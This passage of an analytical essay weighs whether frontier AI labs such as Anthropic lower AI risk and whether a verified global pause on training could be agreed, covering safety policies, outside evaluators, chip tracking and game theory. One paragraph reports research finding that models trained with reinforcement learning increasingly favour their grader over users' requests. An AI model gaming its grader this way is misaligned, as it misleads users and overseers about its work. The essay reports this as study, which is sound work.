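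Amodei argues that Anthropic lowers the overall risk from AI. A lab might do so through its research, by setting standards that rivals copy, by influencing the law, or by being ahead when someone has to decide whether to continue development. The evidence that these methods work is uneven, and it is weakest for being ahead, which might matter most.

### Safety research on the strongest models

Some safety research needs a very capable model. In his September essay, Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

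To meet its own rules on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic used the research to build classifiers, programs that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

Amodei's argument is a better case for studying strong models than for building stronger ones. If researchers can still learn a great deal from today's models, a lab could stop training new ones and keep studying those it has. Researchers also don't have to work for a developer to study its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments that this independent organisation ran jointly with OpenAI. They found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader of their work prefers over what users ask for. But OpenAI had to build those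 models and give Apollo Research access, so outsiders might learn much less if no frontier lab cooperated.

Fast development also makes safety research go out of date. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing the tests doesn't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out. The company says the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A lab that keeps releasing stronger models is partly responsible for that problem.

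### The "race to the top"

Amodei hopes to make companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He insists this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to seem a good fit at Anthropic.

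Safety frameworks are better documented. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and by early 2026 GovAI counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic.

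Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because governments were also pushing for frameworks of this kind. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. But governments probably found it easier to ask for a framework once a leading company had written one.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic has to stay competitive to pull its rivals towards safety, and that staying competitive leads them to race towards superintelligence too. He also considers Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, every company could match Anthropic's standards and still build something that kills everyone.

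### How Anthropic loosened its own policy

A company that others copy can also lead them to lower their safety standards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. GovAI's analysis describes the main changes.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind a model's capabilities | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
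| Security against theft of models by hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automating AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| How rivals affect future safeguards | Anthropic starts high and may go lower if rivals do not match it | Anthropic starts lower and goes higher if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
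| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and its promise to pause was never quite unconditional. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second also allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI notes that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct people who thought it was.

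Anthropic's reasons for the change are fairly good. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and thought one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, describes its highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible". The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

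Even if Anthropic had good reasons for the change, it makes it harder to argue that the company's presence raises standards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. GovAI is more hopeful because Anthropic also promised a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards, provided the cost is comparable. If every company made that promise, one company's improvement could spread to all of them. But if every company also copied the rule of starting with low standards and raising them when others do, no company would have to raise its standards first.

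### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models' alignment during and after training. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

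By the end of the month, six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic signed, as did Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, a looser promise than Amodei's.

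Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had received employee-like access and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed a month later with a narrower programme. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. If an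 employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for choosing credible partners without being forced to, but notes that it presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Altman explicitly agreed with Amodei when he made that pledge, so Anthropic's example seems to have influenced OpenAI, although OpenAI imitated only part of it.

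Wider access has not given the public a full view of Anthropic either. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a sensible reason from a company worried about a race, but it leaves readers having to trust METR's judgement on points they can't check, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

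Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators can stay independent when a company invites them in voluntarily. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. He expects evaluators to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, since they earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn. He compares their position to that of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, which addresses one conflict of interest but not the one created by job offers. Benton moved from Anthropic to METR, which shows that not everyone chooses the higher-paying job, but also that the field is small.

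### Influence on the law

Anthropic supported SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the company helped pass it, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He also publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation without a federal law to replace it.

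When a frontier lab already publishes a safety framework, its competitors will struggle to argue to legislators that publishing one is impossible. A campaign group can't provide that kind of example. GovAI thinks companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. These laws are probably the best evidence that Anthropic's presence has changed what other developers do, because developers can't abandon a legal duty as easily as a voluntary promise.

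But the state laws Anthropic backed mainly require disclosure, which helps outsiders see what companies are doing but gives no one the power to block a dangerous model. Amodei says this was the right approach at the time because rules written before the risks were clear could have missed the most important risks. He now wants binding tests like those for aircraft. Anthropic conceded in February that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. GovAI responded that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for the regulation that would solve it.

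Karpf distrusts Anthropic's lobbying. He thinks Amodei is sincere but asks only for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as making every company adopt the testing that Anthropic already does. A rule could benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer, but legislators have a reason to be more sceptical of Anthropic's advice than of advice from someone with no stake in the outcome.

### Being ahead when the critical decisions come

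The most ambitious hope is that a careful company will be ahead when AI systems can build their successors with little human help. A company with a comfortable lead could spend months testing a system, or refuse to continue, without immediately losing that lead. If that happens, one good decision could do more for safety than years of research papers.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes gives up commercial advantage to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. Other companies have also accepted delays. Berkowitz notes that in August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model because of cybersecurity concerns. This weakens the argument that Anthropic in particular has to be in front.

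Amodei also concedes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. A company could therefore stay slightly behind the leader and keep some influence over standards, but it would give up the chance to make the critical decision first. Whether to push for the lead depends heavily on how much that chance is worth.

None of this shows what a company would do at the decisive moment. Small sacrifices are some evidence of character, but a company that waited two weeks before using a new model might not wait two years when its shareholders, government and staff wanted it to continue. Coxon expected pressure to win out, while Amodei expects Anthropic to stop if it ever concludes that safe AI is impossible.

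Employees can make the same bet on a smaller scale. A safety researcher may stay for years mainly to be present when a warning could matter. Most researchers would have to rely on persuasion, but Christiano has a stronger claim to influence because he sits on a committee that can halt a release.

### Several companies that each trust themselves most

If the leaders of four companies each think theirs is the most responsible, at least three of them are wrong. An outsider who knew nothing else about the companies could give each leader at most a 25% chance of being right.

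An AI lab can do some good without being the most responsible one, for example by publishing useful research or supporting a sensible law. But a lab that takes the lead displaces another, so it makes the outcome safer only if it would use the lead better than the lab it displaced, and if that gain is larger than any danger its entry added to the race.

People inside a company are badly placed to judge whether it is more careful than its rivals. They see their own colleagues worry, argue and delay things, but they know their rivals mostly through products, press releases and gossip. A researcher at Anthropic and one at OpenAI might therefore each think the other's company is careless, and both could be reasoning honestly from what they have seen. METR now works inside both companies, so it could eventually compare them better than either can, though the differences in its access to each will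 make that harder.

### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg identified a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic actor decides for all of them. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

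Imagine that five labs can each switch on a system that improves itself, and that doing so would be a mistake. Each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and the labs' errors are independent. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%, so

chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Each lab in this example has a 10% chance of error, but if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five errs is about 40%. To bring the group's risk down to 10%, each lab would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2%. Real labs read the same research and hire from the same places, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always erred together, the group's risk would be 10%, so for labs with similar but not identical views it would lie between 10% and 40%.

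The curse matters even if nobody is reckless or greedy, because a lab that sincerely wants to do what is best can still go ahead only because it has made an honest error. The three philosophers suggest that actors in this position should pool their information, or give weight to others' decisions to hold back on the same evidence. If only one of five executives thinks a system is safe, that executive should doubt their own judgement before doubting that of the other four.

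A careful lab with a large lead would partly escape the unilateralist's curse. If no other lab could yet build the system, only one judgement would count, and the risk would be 10%. If rivals were only weeks behind, the lab could decide correctly and a rival could soon decide wrongly. So the curse is a reason to try to be ahead only if the lead is long enough to use.

It also applies less neatly to founding another lab. Once several companies are building frontier AI, a new founder no longer decides whether humanity builds it. The founder has to judge whether one more competitor would help, and an optimist can get that wrong too.

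### Who founds, who joins and who leaves

A lab's founders and staff will tend to believe it has a good influence, whether or not it does. People who expected a new frontier lab to do harm mostly didn't found one. People who doubt they can improve a lab from inside are less likely to take a job there, and those who come to doubt it later tend to leave, as Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh did.

In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 700 correctly judge whether the lab makes the world safer or does harm, and 300 judge wrongly. Everyone who thinks it does harm resigns. An outsider who then surveyed the remaining staff would find unanimous confidence that the lab makes the world safer, whether or not it does, and would learn nothing from the survey. The number of resignations would be much more informative, since 300 people would resign if the lab made the world safer and 700 if it did harm.

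Real resignations are harder to interpret, because people also leave for better offers and stay for their friends, salaries or visas. Some people also stay despite having concerns. Marks, for example, stayed and signed the July letter about slowing automated AI development.

A defender of the labs can fairly reply that selection explains who holds a belief without showing that the belief is false. Nearly all lifeguards believe in their work because people who think it useless rarely take the job, yet lifeguards do save lives. Selection only makes the staff's confidence weak evidence. Better evidence of whether Anthropic makes AI safer would be what its rivals copied, which laws it helped to pass and how much it sped up the race. The confidence of people who campaign for a halt is weak evidence too, since few of them would have chosen that work if they had thought a careful lab could do more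 good.

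## Whether a coordinated global pause could be agreed and verified

Two people who agree about all the dangers of AI can still favor opposite strategies if they disagree about whether governments could stop every frontier lab at once. Someone who thinks governments could do this has little need to decide which lab is the most careful, while someone who thinks it is impossible has to work with the labs that exist.

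Suppose Nora and Luis both put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if AI development continues as it is. Both think a coordinated pause that held would cut the risk to 8%. They also think a failed attempt would raise it to 24%, perhaps because careful countries would slow down for a while and careless ones would not. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, then

risk if the world attempts a pause = 8s + 24(1 − s) = 24 − 16s percent

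The result is below 20% only if s is more than 25%.

| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Risk if the world attempts a pause | Change from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | +4 points |
| 10% | 22.4% | +2.4 points |
| 25% | 20% | 0 |
| 40% | 17.6% | −2.4 points |
| 100% | 8% | −12 points |

Nora campaigns for an attempt at a coordinated global pause because she thinks it has a 40% chance of success. Luis puts the chance at 10%, so he doesn't campaign for one. He thinks an attempt would do exactly as much harm as she thinks it would do good.

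The threshold for trying depends on what they stand to gain and lose. An attempt gains 12 points if it succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, so it breaks even at a 25% chance of success. If a failed attempt lost only 1 point, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and Luis would campaign too.

An attempt at a pause succeeds only if countries agree to it and then keep to it. Luis could reach 10% by giving an agreement a 12.5% chance of being made and an 80% chance of holding once made, or the other way round. A friendly summit between the American and Chinese presidents might change his mind if he mainly doubts that countries would agree, but if he mainly worries about cheating, he would need to see better ways of detecting it.

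### Why sceptics expect a deal to fail

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a deal.

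He proposed a smaller slowdown instead. Democracies would deny authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment, which would delay those states by a few years. The democracies could then use that lead to build AI more carefully, with laws and industry standards to restrain competition among their own companies. But he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year.

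That complaint is good evidence for his pessimism. Governments that won't accept a measure aimed at their rivals seem unlikely to accept one that also restrains themselves. His claim that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor is weaker support. An inevitable technology can still be delayed by ten years, which is roughly what many supporters of a pause are asking for.

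Amodei's alternative is also in tension with his claim about enforcement. If democracies can slow a country's AI development by restricting its access to chips, that control also gives them some power to enforce a treaty. He could reply that export controls require only the cooperation of friendly suppliers, whereas a treaty requires Chinese consent to inspections in China. That difference makes enforcement difficult, but not obviously impossible.

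Five months later, in June 2026, his company, Anthropic, examined the enforcement problem in more detail in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The paper compares AI with nuclear missiles and concludes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A silo stays in place and has only one use, whereas a training run is software, and the data centre that hosts it may spend the next day answering customers' questions. The paper also distinguishes detecting a violation from verifying compliance. To detect a violation, a country has to notice a forbidden training run, which is already difficult with AI. Verifying compliance is harder because the country has to satisfy itself that no such run is happening anywhere.

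Favaro and Clark add that the temptation to cheat would be enormous, because a developer that secretly kept working could take the lead. A credible pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. A pause by one lab would be easier to arrange, but Favaro and Clark think it would accomplish much less.

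Sceptics can quote almost all of this, but Favaro and Clark write that the world would benefit from having the option to pause, and they promise research on the systems that would make it credible. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if those systems existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. So far this position has required no sacrifice from the company, because nobody has met the conditions.

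The companies also have a lot of money at stake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of $965 billion the week before it published the report. Three of the main labs were preparing to sell shares, and she thought they were unlikely to agree on a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew Chinese readers' attention to the same timing. Whatever Anthropic's motive was, the timing gave those readers a reason to distrust the proposal.

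These companies could survive a treaty that paused training at every lab, because they could keep selling their current models and would save the cost of training new ones. But investors are paying for growth from better models, so shareholders would have a strong reason to lobby against the treaty.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

People who think a deal could hold usually point first to the hardware. A frontier training run needs at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory packaged with them. A few governments acting together could therefore count almost every new chip as it left the factory and record who bought it.

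Verifying a pause will get harder if China builds its own supply chain. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was developing its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind". If he is right, there is still time to set up a register of chips while most of the best ones come from a few factories outside China. Otherwise, a register would soon depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

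Inspectors would also have to find the chips already in use. If the world had ten million advanced AI chips, losing track of 1% would leave 100,000 unaccounted for, enough for a very large training run. But they would be difficult to hide in one place. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can detect the construction and the cooling equipment, and a sudden demand for that much electricity is hard to disguise. A violator could spread the chips over many small sites, but training one model across distant sites is slower and more awkward.

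Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs and use it to show inspectors that every snapshot came from a permitted run. To check the record was genuine, inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the training and compare the results.

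They would not need to examine many chips. If a forbidden run had used 5% of the chips in a declared data centre, and inspectors checked 60 at random, then

chance of catching it = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of chips inspectors must check at random is nearly the same whether the building holds ten thousand chips or a million. But random checks work only on chips that inspectors know about, so they can't reveal a secret data centre.

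Shavit's method also needs chips that their owners can't tamper with, and most of today's chips lack the necessary features. Until new ones replace them, inspectors could rely on cruder measures, such as removing the fast connections between groups of chips. The chips could still run models for customers but would struggle to train a large model together. This works less well against reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time producing answers for a program to grade, and from outside that looks a lot like ordinary use.

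A secret project to evade the pause would also need skilled staff, any of whom might talk to a foreign intelligence service or a journalist. A treaty could protect and reward those who did. This safeguard will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer staff and so have fewer potential informants.

Each verification method has a gap, but a country that cheated would have to evade all of them. A country with a 60% chance of evading each of four independent checks would have only a 13% chance of evading all four. The true chance would be higher, because real checks overlap and a country able to deceive inspectors is probably good at silencing informants too.

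### A treaty that stops and a treaty that slows

In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the computation that outside researchers estimate went into GPT-4. Runs between a hundredth of that limit and the limit itself would be legal but monitored. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility. At half their top speed, 16 of those chips would take about four years to reach the limit, so a cluster small enough to go undeclared would be of little use for breaking the ban.

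A fixed limit on computing power restricts developers less as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, after three years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 27 times as many today, more than GPT-4 needed. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to catch. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a better training method can start as an idea on a whiteboard. Enforcement is also getting harder as AI becomes good at the kind of work the ban would have to cover. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 its best model made a small training program run about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The company warns against reading this as a real-world gain in training speed.

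The researchers at MIRI thought their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it straight away, but wrote that the political will did not yet exist. In Luis's terms, they thought countries were unlikely to sign the agreement, but that it had a decent chance of holding if they did.

In July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors at the AI Futures Project asked the United States and China to agree to something less drastic, a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* reports. Several companies in several countries would keep making their models more capable, but slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo wants the companies to be transparent about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

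Companies and governments should accept a slowdown more readily than a ban, since companies would still have new products and governments would not have to give up on superintelligence permanently. But a slowdown could be harder to police. Any large training run violates MIRI's draft, so inspectors need only find one, whereas under a slowdown they would have to judge whether permitted runs were going too fast. Openness is meant to solve this problem, because rivals who can read each other's research will notice if one of them suddenly pulls ahead.

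But openness would also give Chinese companies most of what American companies know, which the US government has spent years trying to prevent. American officials who want to stay ahead might find openness harder to accept than the slowdown. Axios lists other obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Kokotajlo answers that recommending what would work is still good, even if the audience probably won't listen. He and Luis could agree about the odds and still disagree about whether a proposal is worth publishing.

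### What nuclear arms control can and cannot teach

Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that verification is possible. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The two governments distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now, but they could still reach an agreement because each could check what the other was doing.

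AI also resembles nuclear weapons in depending on something scarce. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can produce and which inspectors have tracked for decades. Advanced chips could play the same part in verifying an AI pause. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. How to build them has been widely understood for most of that time, so a simple design doesn't by itself make a technology's spread unstoppable.

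An AI pause differs from nuclear arms control in several ways. The chips that train a dangerous model also run hospital software and render special effects for films, while bomb-grade uranium has hardly any other use. A thief can copy a finished model in hours, but a missile has to be physically moved. AI companies could also earn trillions of dollars a year by selling to the public, a market that missiles never had.

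Cheating might also bring a bigger advantage under an AI treaty than under a nuclear one. If the Soviet Union had hidden 20 missiles, America would still have had thousands of warheads with which to retaliate, so inspectors could miss a few without much danger. Missing even one secret AI project would be far more dangerous, because a country that built a superintelligence it could control might dominate everyone else. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then ran the largest secret germ-weapons programme in history.

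The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* puts time first among the obstacles. It quotes Anthropic's admission that earlier verification systems took decades to build and that the world doesn't have that long. It also calls the history of arms control an inadequate model for the future.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a more encouraging precedent on speed. America, Britain and the Soviet Union had argued about a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, mostly over inspections. In July 1963 their negotiators finished a treaty in under two weeks by banning only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. They left out underground explosions, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. Negotiators of an AI pause could likewise start with the largest data centres, which are the easiest to see, rather than wait for a method that would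 catch everything. The treaty is also a warning, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and continued them for almost thirty years.

### How Washington and Beijing have responded

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump answered within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. He then wrote on social media that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on the same day a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". People in China also suspected that a slowdown was a way for America to protect its lead.

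This suspicion is reasonable, because a freeze would keep whoever is ahead in the lead, and many American supporters of pacing also want to keep advanced chips from China. To accept an offer, Beijing would probably need something in return, such as access to chips or a share in running the inspections.

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote that the White House and its allies were isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without rules from governments. Amodei's January argument assumed that democracies might stop and authoritarian states would refuse, but by September the American president was objecting more vocally than the Chinese one. Xi's words don't prove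 that China would stop, since a country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the country ahead, and nobody has tested him by making an offer.

The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to parallel announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called it the AI Dialogue. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the American proposal behind the channel, a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The agreement was some progress from an earlier summit in May, after which China announced an AI dialogue but America issued no similar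 statement, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted at the time.

Bessent told a New York audience before the next summit, in Shenzhen, China, that he hoped to build the notification channel and exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

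Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two men still differed as they had in September, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent announced a more specific agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He also said American labs must keep their lead. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work.

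None of these agreements limits the training of AI models, so Luis could fairly say that the autumn's events support his 10%. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judges that serious cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. Nora could answer that in about ten weeks the two governments went from almost no formal contact about AI to an incident channel and a vague promise of guardrails. She could add that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, only weeks before they agreed on the test ban. But the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had badly frightened both governments. That sequence fits Garekar's prediction better than Nora's hopes.

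The next steps in talks between the United States and China should be more informative than the last ones. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be the first agenda item to impose duties on the companies. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they discuss rules for developers, Luis should raise his estimate a little, and if they discuss only trade, Nora should lower hers.

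### Two games that call for different remedies

Whether a deal is possible depends partly on whether countries, like labs, are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a simple model with two countries, each can pause or race, and each scores the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Both score them in the same way, each from its own side.

| Outcome for this country | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
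|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| It races while the other pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It pauses while the other races | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in which outcome scores highest. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country scores one point more by racing, whatever the other country does, so both race and get 2 points each instead of the 3 they would get if both paused. Trust doesn't help, because a country would race even if it were certain its rival would pause.

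In the assurance game, trust decides the outcome. If a country thinks the other will pause with probability t, then

expected score from pausing = 4t + 1(1 − t) = 1 + 3t

expected score from racing = 3t + 2(1 − t) = 2 + t

Pausing is better for a country if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pause. Two countries that each give the other a 60% chance of pausing will both pause, and two that each give it a 40% chance will both race, even if the countries want the same things in both cases.

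In the assurance game, inspections only have to reassure each country that the other has paused, because a country that sees its rival's data centres standing idle has no reason left to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections have to make cheating a worse choice than keeping the agreement. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and that the other country then starts racing too. The cheat can expect a score of 4 − 2d, against 3 for keeping the agreement, so cheating is the worse choice once d is more than 50%. Even countries that want to cheat could therefore keep a treaty if inspectors were fairly good, though it would take a much higher chance of being caught to deter a country that thought one secret success would give it permanent dominance.

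Whether a country has a reason to cheat on a pause depends on what its leaders believe about AI. If a president thinks his scientists could control a superintelligence, he will see building one while his rival pauses as a victory. Trump's remark about winning fits this view. If he thinks a superintelligence would escape from whoever built it, he has no reason to cheat, because building one could kill him even if his rival pauses. A person who thinks alignment is nearly impossible therefore has a reason to be hopeful about a treaty, since every government that comes to share this belief will want to keep to it. Someone who mainly fears that China will control AI and use it to dominate others will expect a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating. This may be part of why MIRI's researchers wrote a treaty while Amodei looked for ways to stay ahead, though both think AI could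 be catastrophic.

In an assurance game, the belief that a pause is impossible can help make it impossible. If prominent people in Washington keep insisting that China will never stop, American officials lower their estimate of the chance that China would pause, and they race. Chinese officials see America racing and become less confident that America would pause, so they race too. Each side then treats the other's racing as evidence that it would never have paused, although both would have paused if they had expected the other to.

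The same thing can happen among campaigners. Suppose an attempt at a pause has a 40% chance of success if most worried people support it and a 10% chance if few do. With Nora's and Luis's numbers, it makes sense for a person to join only if they expect wide support. If nearly everyone expects little support, few will join and the chance will be 10%. Meanwhile, the engineers who might have improved the inspections will have found other work, so a later attempt would be harder.

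Believing that a pause is possible would not be enough to produce one. Countries would still need a way to find hidden data centres, and in a prisoner's dilemma, an optimistic country that stops without inspections loses out to any that continue. But a sceptic who gives a verified pause only a 10% chance, and who accepts that low expectations can themselves make a pause less likely, has a reason to support research on verification. Such research is inexpensive compared with the damage a failed pause could do, and it could show whether the 10% reflects the limits of the technology or countries' low expectations of each other. Anthropic, which has said it would pause if it could verify that others had done so, has promised to do some of this research and is one of the few organisations with the money and chips for it.

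## Whether a pause would lower the risk

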